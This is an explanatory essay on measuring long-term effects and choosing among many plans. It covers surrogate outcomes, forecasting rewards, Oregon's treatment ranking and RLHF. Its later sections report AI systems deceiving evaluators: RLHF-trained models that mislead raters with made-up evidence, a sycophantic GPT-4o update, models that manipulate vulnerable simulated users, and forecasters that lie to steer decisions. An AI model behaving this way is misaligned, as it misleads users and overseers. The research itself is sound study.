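$$E[Y \mid D=1] - E[Y \mid D=0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid D=1] + \big(E[Y(0)\mid D=1] - E[Y(0)\mid D=0]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the average effect on those who received treatment. The term in brackets is selection bias, the amount by which the groups would have differed without treatment. If counsellors had picked the boys they thought most promising, or most desperate, this bias could have been larger than the effect. Assigning boys by coin toss makes the bias zero on average, and pairing similar boys beforehand reduces the chance differences that remain.

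By the 1970s, 72 per cent of the treated men had a criminal record, the same percentage as in the control group. Without the controls, McCord's records would have been nearly useless. A reader who saw only the figure for the treated men might have thought the programme disastrous, or fairly successful if they assumed that these boys were bound for trouble.

Delay and the missing comparison are separate obstacles, and solving one does not help with the other. Researchers could have followed the treated men for another thirty years without observing $Y_i(0)$, the outcome without treatment, for any of them. Even a perfect control group in 1939 would not have made the results available sooner.

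### Early measurements in place of late ones

Researchers who cannot wait for the outcome they care about often measure a surrogate outcome instead. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs did save lives. Its doctors first gave each patient a drug to check that it suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients who responded to stay on the drug or take a placebo.

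After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the matching placebo. The drugs had the effect on the heartbeat that doctors had seen before, but they more than doubled the death rate.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out a more careful way to use early results in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Suppose a government wants to know how job training affects employment over nine years. Analysts first take a set of people whose whole nine years are on record and learn to predict the long-term outcome $Y$ from a collection of early outcomes $S$, such as employment in each of the first six quarters. That prediction, $h(S) = E[Y \mid S]$, is the surrogate index. They then run a randomised trial of the training, measure only the early outcomes, and compare the average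 index in the two groups:

$$\hat\tau = E[h(S)\mid D=1] - E[h(S)\mid D=0].$$

The method works only if $Y$ is independent of $D$ once $S$ is known, meaning that if two people have the same early outcomes, knowing which of them had the training doesn't help predict how they fare later. The link between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the trial as in the older data. The economists tried the method on a Californian job-training experiment whose long-term results were already known. Six quarters of employment data were enough to estimate the nine-year effect accurately, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than those of the estimate from the nine-year data.

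The heart drugs broke the first condition because they affected survival by a route that bypassed the extra beats. No formula based on extra beats could have detected that effect. Using several early outcomes makes such a route less likely to go unnoticed. The economists also derive limits on how wrong the index can be when the condition fails, but those limits depend on assumptions about the effects the index misses. An index built from the Cambridge-Somerville court records of 1948 and 1956 would have predicted almost no later effect, because the two groups' records hardly differed. That prediction would have been wrong if McCord was right about the later harm.

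Search makes the condition harder to satisfy. The Californian programme was designed to get participants into lasting work, and early employment was a fair sign of whether it had succeeded. A search that scored thousands of programme designs by the index would also find designs that put people into temporary jobs lasting only the six quarters that the index covers.

### The cost of testing a thousand programmes

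Suppose 5 per cent of people suffer some harm, such as a serious injury, and a programme might reduce this to 4 per cent. The number of people needed in each arm of a trial is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference when none exists, which makes $z_{\alpha/2}$ equal to 1.96, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which makes $z_\beta$ equal to 0.84. The formula then gives

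$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.0384)}{0.0001} \approx 6{,}700.$$

One trial needs about 13,500 people across its two arms, so a search over 1,000 candidate programmes would need more than 13 million. Sharing one control group among all the programmes would halve that. But if none of the programmes had any effect, about 25 would still look significantly helpful by luck, and a search that kept the best performer would keep one of those. The simplest correction for these false positives raises the requirement to about 20,600 people per arm, or 41 million in total with separate controls. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many people.

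Websites run experiments on this scale all the time, because a click arrives within seconds and takes no effort to record. Trials can also drop failing candidates early and move participants to better ones, which makes them much more efficient when results come in quickly. An outcome like McCord's provides no results to act on for decades. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of rounds, one after another. The Cambridge-Somerville study took 39 years, from the first counselling visits to McCord's 1978 paper, to complete the equivalent of one round with one candidate.

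### Training on questions that have since resolved

Researchers can score a model on real outcomes without waiting for them by asking about past events and hiding how they turned out. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way in *Future-as-Label*. They took news articles published up to a cut-off date and generated yes-or-no questions about events in politics, economics and business that were expected to resolve later. The model, Qwen3-32B, saw only material from before the cut-off and answered each question with a probability. Every event resolved after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered the answer.

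A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and decided whether each event had happened. The forecaster then received a reward of

$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster maximises its expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose it believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.61, while an overconfident 0.9 gives −0.76, because the rare misses cost so much.

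The model reasoned separately to four forecasts for each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four. One outcome is weak evidence about a forecast's quality, because an overconfident 0.9 scores better than a sensible 0.7 if the event happens. Over 5,120 training questions, much of this luck averages out.

The researchers tested the model on later questions, including 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The original model scored 0.247, barely better. After training it scored 0.179, while a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The average difference between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right fell from 0.22 to 0.10.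 An earlier method, which Turtel and colleagues attribute to Halawi and others, used outcomes less directly. A model wrote several forecasts for each question, and the researchers trained it to imitate the ones that turned out best.

This kind of verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model. A model can learn to write answers that a reward model overrates, but the wording of a forecast can't change whether a court ruled last March. The second model never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise that the forecaster can't exploit.

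The range of questions is narrow, though. The events resolved within days or weeks, and Turtel and colleagues discarded any whose outcome they could not establish with high confidence. That favours questions such as whether a parliament will pass a childcare subsidy over whether the subsidy will help children. To train on 20-year questions in the same way today, developers would need thousands of questions from around 2006 whose answers are now clear, and a model trained on nothing written since then. Otherwise they must rely on skill at short forecasts carrying over to long ones, which is uncertain.

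### Forecasts of actions that nobody takes

A model that forecasts events very well may still be a poor guide to action. Suppose a model had been trained only on data from the treated boys, 42 per cent of whom had a serious conviction by 1956, to predict which of them would have one. It might have become very accurate, with well-calibrated forecasts and a high score. But that score would not have depended on whether counselling helped, because the model would never have had to predict what happened to a boy without it.

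Training on resolved events rewards a good estimate of $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of an outcome given what the forecaster knows. Someone choosing a plan needs $P(Y \mid \text{do}(a), X)$, the probability of the outcome if they take action $a$. The two can differ so much that an action that predicts more of an outcome actually causes less of it. Towns that hire more police officers often have more crime, because crime is why they hired them. A model can use that pattern to forecast crime well, but that won't help a mayor decide whether to hire more officers.

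One obvious remedy, asking the forecaster about each possible action separately, leaves every forecast uncheckable except the one for the action taken. A government considering 1,000 versions of the subsidy could ask for 1,000 conditional forecasts of the form "if you adopt this version, child poverty will fall by a tenth", and adopt the version with the best forecast. It would then learn whether that forecast was accurate, but the other 999 would never resolve, however long it waited.

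A forecaster that aims only to maximise its score can exploit this. Suppose it estimates that plan A has a 60 per cent chance of success and plan B a 5 per cent chance, and that the government will adopt whichever plan it rates higher. If it forecasts honestly, the government adopts plan A, and the expected log score is −0.67 because the outcome is hard to predict. If it instead rates plan A at 4 per cent and plan B at its true 5 per cent, the government adopts plan B, which has a 95 per cent chance of failing, and the expected score rises to −0.20. The false forecast about plan A doesn't lower the score, because nobody tries plan A.

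The computer scientists Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder worked out in 2011 when this problem disappears. Let the decision-maker choose at random after seeing the forecasts, taking action $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, and divide the score for whichever action it takes by that probability. If $S_a$ is the expected score of the forecast about action $a$ should that action be taken, the forecaster's overall expected score is

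$$\sum_a \pi_a \cdot \frac{S_a}{\pi_a} = \sum_a S_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster no longer gains anything by steering the decision, and its best policy is an honest forecast for every action. But this works only if every $\pi_a$ is greater than zero. They proved that if any is zero, no scoring scheme can guarantee strict incentives for honesty. The decision-maker therefore has to be willing to take any action on the list, including the ones that look worst. Cabot's coin toss met the same requirement by giving each boy in a pair an even chance of going without a counsellor.

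The requirement causes more problems when there are many plans. Suppose the government adopts its favourite of 1,000 subsidies nine times in ten and divides the remaining probability equally among the rest. One time in ten, it would carry out a plan it thought inferior. Each of those plans would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of being chosen, so the score of any that was chosen would be multiplied by about 10,000, making the training signal extremely noisy. This may be tolerable for a choice between two web pages, but it is much less so when some of the plans might do serious and irreversible damage. An honest forecast matters most for those plans.

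*Future-as-Label* avoids the incentive to mislead, because its forecasts concern events that had already happened and nobody acted on them. The difficulty would begin once people used such a model to choose what to do. Developers could reduce it by training on the results of past randomised trials, where random assignment provides the comparison, so that a correct forecast is about cause and effect. Such a model could help people decide which programmes to test next. However, it would have learned only from the kinds of programme that people had been willing to try, and a search over its predictions would tend to pick unfamiliar plans that the model overrates.

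In a 2014 paper, Chen and her co-authors also found a way to avoid the random choice. The decision-maker asks a single expert to recommend one action and bases the expert's reward on how well things turn out. An expert who wants the largest expected reward will recommend the action it believes best, and the decision-maker can take it. The expert has a reason to be honest, but nobody learns whether the recommended action was best, because the others were never tried. Someone also has to measure the outcome before rewarding the expert, which for a childcare subsidy could mean waiting until the children have grown up.

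## Disagreement about what is good: Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

Even if every outcome were recorded, someone would still have to decide which outcomes were better. Oregon once tried to do this with a formula.

In 1987 a seven-year-old Oregon boy, Coby Howard, died after the state's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had stopped covering the bone-marrow transplant he needed. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) reports that his death sharpened a debate about what the programme should cover. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care. In 1989 the legislature voted to insure everyone below the federal poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A new Health Services Commission of five doctors,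 a nurse, a social worker and four consumers had to rank treatments from most to least important. Legislators would then set a budget, and the programme would cover as many treatments as the budget allowed, starting from the top of the list.

### The formula and the first list

The Commission ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. For each pair, Oregon clinicians estimated how likely a typical patient was to be healthy, dead or living with particular symptoms five years later, with the treatment and without it. To value the symptoms, interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to rate each one from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). If $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the chances of ending in state $k$ with and without treatment, and $q_k$ is the value of that state on a scale from 0 to 1, the net benefit is

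$$B = \sum_k (p_k - p'_k)\,q_k.$$

The Commission multiplied this benefit, $B$, by the number of years it would last, $D$, and divided the cost of treatment, $C$, by the product. The result, $C/(B \times D)$, is the cost of one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health or its equivalent. The Commission ranked treatments with a lower cost per QALY higher.

Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces a 1992 evaluation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that includes a worked example for chronic ear infection surgery. Treatment raised a child's expected value from 0.721 to 0.962. The surgery cost $1,500 and the benefit lasted 69 years, so each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) cost about $90. But the clinicians had assumed that 15 per cent of untreated children would die within five years,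 compared with 1 per cent of treated children. This surprising estimate accounts for roughly half the benefit.

The Commission released its first list in May 1990. David Hadorn, a doctor who had advised it, published some of the underlying figures the following year:

| Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years of benefit | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
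| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

One appendectomy cost as much as about 151 tooth cappings. By the formula, those cappings together produced 48 QALYs and the appendectomy, which usually saves a life, produced 47, so tooth capping ranked just above appendectomy.

The list set off a public argument about rationing, and the Commission dropped it. *Priority setting in health care*, a comparison of eight countries, attributes this to public outcry over the ranking. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, say instead in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the list conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. They give the example of crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, for which a cheap and effective treatment ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious diseases.

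### Bad data, or the wrong question?

The data were poor. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the list with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found a rank correlation of −0.08, so the two orders were practically unrelated. The telephone survey also produced odd values. Having to stay in a hospital or nursing home took 0.049 off a person's quality-of-life score, slightly less than wearing glasses did (0.055). Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea took off 0.370, almost as much as a bad burn over large areas of the body (0.372). Better survey questions and clinical studies would have improved the data.

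Even if every number in the table were exactly right, many people would still refuse to let someone die of appendicitis to cap 151 teeth. The ethicist Albert Jonsen named this response the "rule of rescue" in 1986, and *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* uses Oregon as a well-known case of it. A defender of the formula could reply that small benefits to many people are real benefits, and that a budget spent on rescues leaves much ordinary suffering untreated. More accurate measurements would not settle this disagreement, which is about whether small benefits to many people can together matter as much as saving a life.

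### Revision by hand and the federal objection

For its second attempt, the Commission sorted the treatments into 17 categories, such as maternity care and fatal conditions that treatment can cure completely. It ranked the categories by their value to society, their value to the patient and whether they were essential to basic care, and initially ordered the treatments within each category by net benefit. Finally, the commissioners moved treatments that seemed to be in the wrong place. They used what the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) calls a "reasonableness" test, in which cost was one of several considerations.

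Staff thought this last step had moved about a quarter of the treatments. The OTA evaluation that Terdal reproduces found that 53 per cent had shifted by at least 25 lines and 24 per cent by at least 100. The calculated benefit had surprisingly little effect on the final order. Eleven people could correct a list of 709 treatments this way, but nobody could do the same for the millions of candidates an AI search might score.

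The state still needed federal permission to use the list. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused it, saying that the method valued a disabled person's life less than that of a person without a disability, contrary to the new Americans with Disabilities Act. His department pointed to studies in which people without a disability rated life with that disability lower than people who had it did, and the Commission had noticed the same pattern in its own survey. When Oregon replaced all the ratings with a constant, more than 120 treatments moved by at least 30 places on the list, and one moved by 161.

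The department also objected to two of the values behind the ranking, "quality of life" and "ability to function", because they favour patients whom treatment can restore to full independence. This objection would apply even if every rating were accurate. According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal lawyers would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners did not think their method was biased, but they removed the survey. Because most measures of health outcomes were forbidden, the commissioners relied more on their own judgement, which is much harder for outsiders to inspect than a survey.

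The federal government approved the amended plan in March 1993. The plan covered treatments down to line 568 and left out the 120 below, and the savings helped to insure another 120,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*. The ranking lasted more than 30 years. In 2026 the state funded 470 of 641 lines, but by 1 January 2027 it must stop using the funding line to limit coverage, a federal requirement according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026).

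### Noise, missing facts and conflicting values

When two people rate something differently, one of them may have answered carelessly. More than a third of the responses to Oregon's telephone survey were inconsistent. Researchers can measure this kind of error by asking the same person the same question twice, and reduce it by averaging ratings. If the errors are independent, the error of an average of $n$ ratings shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

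People may also disagree about what is good because they disagree about the facts. For example, some of the Oregon clinicians' estimates contradicted published trials. Averaging does not help if most of the raters share the same mistake, but showing everyone the evidence should reduce their disagreement.

Other disagreements remain even when everyone has the facts, as with the teeth and the appendix. Researchers can estimate how common these are by giving raters the same evidence, asking them again and counting the remaining disagreements. This count will usually be too high, because some raters might still come to agree if they had more evidence or more time to think.

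The disagreement over disability ratings involves both missing facts and conflicting values. If people without a disability underrate life with one because they don't know what it is like, a survey of disabled people would correct the error. But someone must first decide whose ratings should count. The OTA noted that the country had no consensus on whether to use the values of the average person or those of people who depend heavily on health care. Another survey could not have settled this question, because its designers would have needed the answer to choose whom to ask.

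### Merging raters into one score

Developers who train language models on people's preferences face the same choice, though the standard method makes it for them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how comparisons between pairs of answers become a reward model. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that each answer $i$ has a single hidden quality $r_i$, and that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

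$$\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Training chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The result is the same whether every rater was unsure and leaned slightly towards that answer, or 70 per cent were certain it was better and 30 per cent were certain it was worse. The formula treats all disagreement as noise. One of the survey's examples compares two answers about who is president of South Africa, only one of which is correct. A preference based on that fact enters the training data in the same form as a preference about abortion.

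Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) what the method does when raters differ in ways the model cannot observe. Suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and let $p_{ij}$ be the share who prefer $i$ to $j$. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

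$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}.$$

The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards. The right side is the sum of an answer's vote shares against each of the other answers. Ranking answers by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average vote share, a voting method called the Borda count.

A Borda winner can depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A. With only these two answers, A wins. The developers then add C, a slightly worse version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, and the 55 per cent still like A best while the 45 per cent like it least. A gets 55 per cent of the vote against each rival, so it averages 55 per cent. B gets 45 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so it averages 72.5 per cent and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and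 B.

Votes also leave out how much each person gains or loses. Suppose that choosing A over B makes 55 per cent of people better off by 1 unit and 45 per cent worse off by 10, and that everyone votes for what is better for them. A wins the vote, and its learned reward is higher by about 0.20. But the average change in welfare is

$$0.55 \times 1 - 0.45 \times 10 = -3.95.$$

This calculation assumes that one person's gains can be compared with another's losses, which some economists and philosophers doubt. It also assumes that voters consistently choose the option that is better for them. People who barely care often choose almost at random, so their inconsistency is some evidence of how much is at stake for them. If those who stand to lose always vote for B, A wins only when those who stand to gain pick it more than ten times in eleven.

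Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied this loss of information in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method delivers. Suppose that in the example above, on a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to the minority, while B is worth 1 to the minority and nothing to the majority. Average welfare is then 0.055 under A and 0.45 under B, so choosing A gives a ratio of about 8.2.

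The bounds depend on $\beta$, a number that is larger when people choose more decisively. The distortion of standard preference training can be at least about $\beta$. When training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as developers normally do, distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no limit, depending on which pairs the raters see. A different method looks for a mixture of answers that no alternative would beat in a majority vote. It keeps distortion to about $\beta/2$, and provably no method using such comparisons can guarantee much better. These are worst cases, and distortion may be far lower on ordinary questions. But a search is more likely than chance to find bad cases, because a plan that slightly pleases most people scores well even if it badly harms the rest.

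Siththaranjan and his co-authors suggest learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree, and a cautious system can avoid such answers. Someone still has to decide how cautious the system should be, and therefore how much weight an unhappy minority gets.

### How much do raters disagree?

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022), an early model that learned from human preferences, its trained labellers agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. That figure does not show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from conflicting values. Newer benchmarks try to reduce disagreement by asking narrower questions. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, such as whether an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. OpenAI found that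 its automatic grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but it also means that the doctors' disagreements carry over to the grader.

MoReBench (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to 1,000 moral dilemmas. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning, such as that an answer should address a particular person's interests. Philosophers who disagree about what to do can still agree that an answer left out something important. A model could therefore score well whichever side it took, so the benchmark is much more useful for assessing reasoning than for choosing between plans.

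Developers have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on those with broad support. The process left out statements that divided the participants, such as those that put the common good ahead of individual liberty or the reverse. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank answers to contested questions. It found that they largely agreed with its published rules for model behaviour, and it changed some of the rules where they did not. Participants agreed on much in both exercises, but neither exercise produced a way to score the answers on which they remained divided.

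### Can a search do without agreement?

People disagree less about what is terrible than about what is best. Hardly anyone in Oregon wanted to leave appendicitis untreated, whatever they thought of QALYs. Developers can turn such agreement into fixed limits, reject every plan that crosses one, and search among the rest. These limits would exclude a childcare subsidy that paid for dangerous nurseries, but they would not rank the thousands of acceptable versions, some of which give parents more money and others more time at home. A search needs a ranking to choose among them.

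A fair procedure might supply one. People often accept an election result they dislike, and Oregon held 12 public hearings and 47 community meetings before it ranked anything. DiPrete and Coffman, who helped run the process, report that public support for it never weakened. But about two thirds of the people at the community meetings were health workers, so even a procedure open to everyone can give some groups much more influence. Reasonable procedures can also produce different results. In the example with three answers, a series of majority votes chooses A and a Borda count chooses B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people would consider fair. A public meeting also can't consider a million candidate plans, so a model would have to predict what the meeting would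 decide, and the search would maximise that prediction.

The remaining suggestion is to keep options open by favouring plans that people can reverse. Oregon reviewed its list every two years, and moved cochlear implants up when evidence of their results improved. Waiting works well when new facts will settle the matter, but when values conflict it mostly postpones the decision, and a patient who needs a transplant this year cannot use an option that becomes available in five years. A search designed to preserve options would also need to score how much each option matters, and to whom, so the same disagreement would return. A chatbot can avoid some of this disagreement by adapting its answers to each user, but a government choosing a childcare subsidy has to pick one set of rules for everybody.

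## Judges that can be misled: AI trained on human and automated ratings

People who agree on what they want can still approve something else by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cites an early case from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp a ball using people's ratings of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters knew what grasping was, but from that angle they couldn't see that the hand wasn't doing it.

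### From ratings to a reward

Language models learn from ratings in a similar way. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and developers train a second language model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model is altered to output a single number instead of text. Suppose it scores the chosen answer at 0.2 and the rejected one at 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply only a 38 per cent chance that the rater would make that choice, so the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to raise the first score and lower the second.

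Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it does not test whether an answer is true. Truth affects the score only if raters noticed whether answers were true and the reward model learned to score answers accordingly.

### Raters with three minutes

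Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects the people who judge the results. An answer can be correct, get a rater's approval or get a high score from a reward model without the other two being true. If training produces nonsense that only the reward model scores highly, a developer who reads the output will notice, but wrong answers that people also approve of may fool the developer too.

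The team chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question and two possible answers. It had to choose an answer and argue for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had already established which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

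For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares two models' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code. They found that people checked code by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

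Then 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements mistaken, before → after |
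|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made the models more persuasive, raising overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share of correct answers. With the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than chance.

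The raters had not become careless. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The result was not due to a few gullible people either, since between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the training.

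Before training, the reading model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which alerted raters to its mistakes. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on their tests. One of its programs passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but its code was clearly laid out and the rater found the mistake.

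The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because a model rewarded for passing easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. But the reward imitated the raters realistically, correlating with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as they correlated with one another (0.63). The reading result can't be explained this way, because Chatbot Arena's ratings were a widely accepted source of human preferences and nobody had designed them to encourage deception.

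The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the raters had only minutes. More time might have helped, although Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on it. The team also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. A similar technique had detected bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing in this study.

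### The GPT-4o update

A related fault reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

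OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals that reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It is less sure how much each change contributed, because the update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

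The update generally did well on tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Nobody tested it for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and released the update.

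The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault, because a second measurement adds little if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the update had been trained to attract.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the measurements looked good. Ordinary use had exposed the fault within days, and OpenAI could undo the update quickly. A government that chose a childcare subsidy because everyone liked its description would not discover the policy's faults within days or be able to reverse it quickly.

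Flattery aimed at everyone is also fairly easy to notice. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

An average approval score would make this manipulation look like a small improvement. If manipulating the vulnerable 2 per cent of users raised their approval from 50 to 100 per cent, overall approval would rise by one percentage point. A developer who read 20 random conversations would have a 67 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to treat people differently according to how easily they can be misled, but because the users were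 simulated, it doesn't show how often real products do this.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by the OpenAI researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, studies how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of ratings, so the researchers instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices on 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

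They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. It is zero if nothing has changed, and grows as the model favours answers it would once have given rarely. The distance $d$ is its square root. For best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest scorer of $n$ answers, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

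Measured from the original model's average, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation eats into it. Their values depend on the method and the reward model.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen to make the arithmetic easy, the best-of-n curve gives a distance of 1.18 and a true gain of 0.83 for the best of 10 answers. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 148 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. At about 24 million answers the gain is zero, so the search does no better than picking an answer at random. The small reward model's score would keep rising throughout.

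The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves fell more slowly. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

In the best-of-1,000 calculation with independent, normally distributed errors, more search always helped a little, so errors of that kind cannot explain the fall. Gao and his co-authors attribute it mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even after extra words stop helping.

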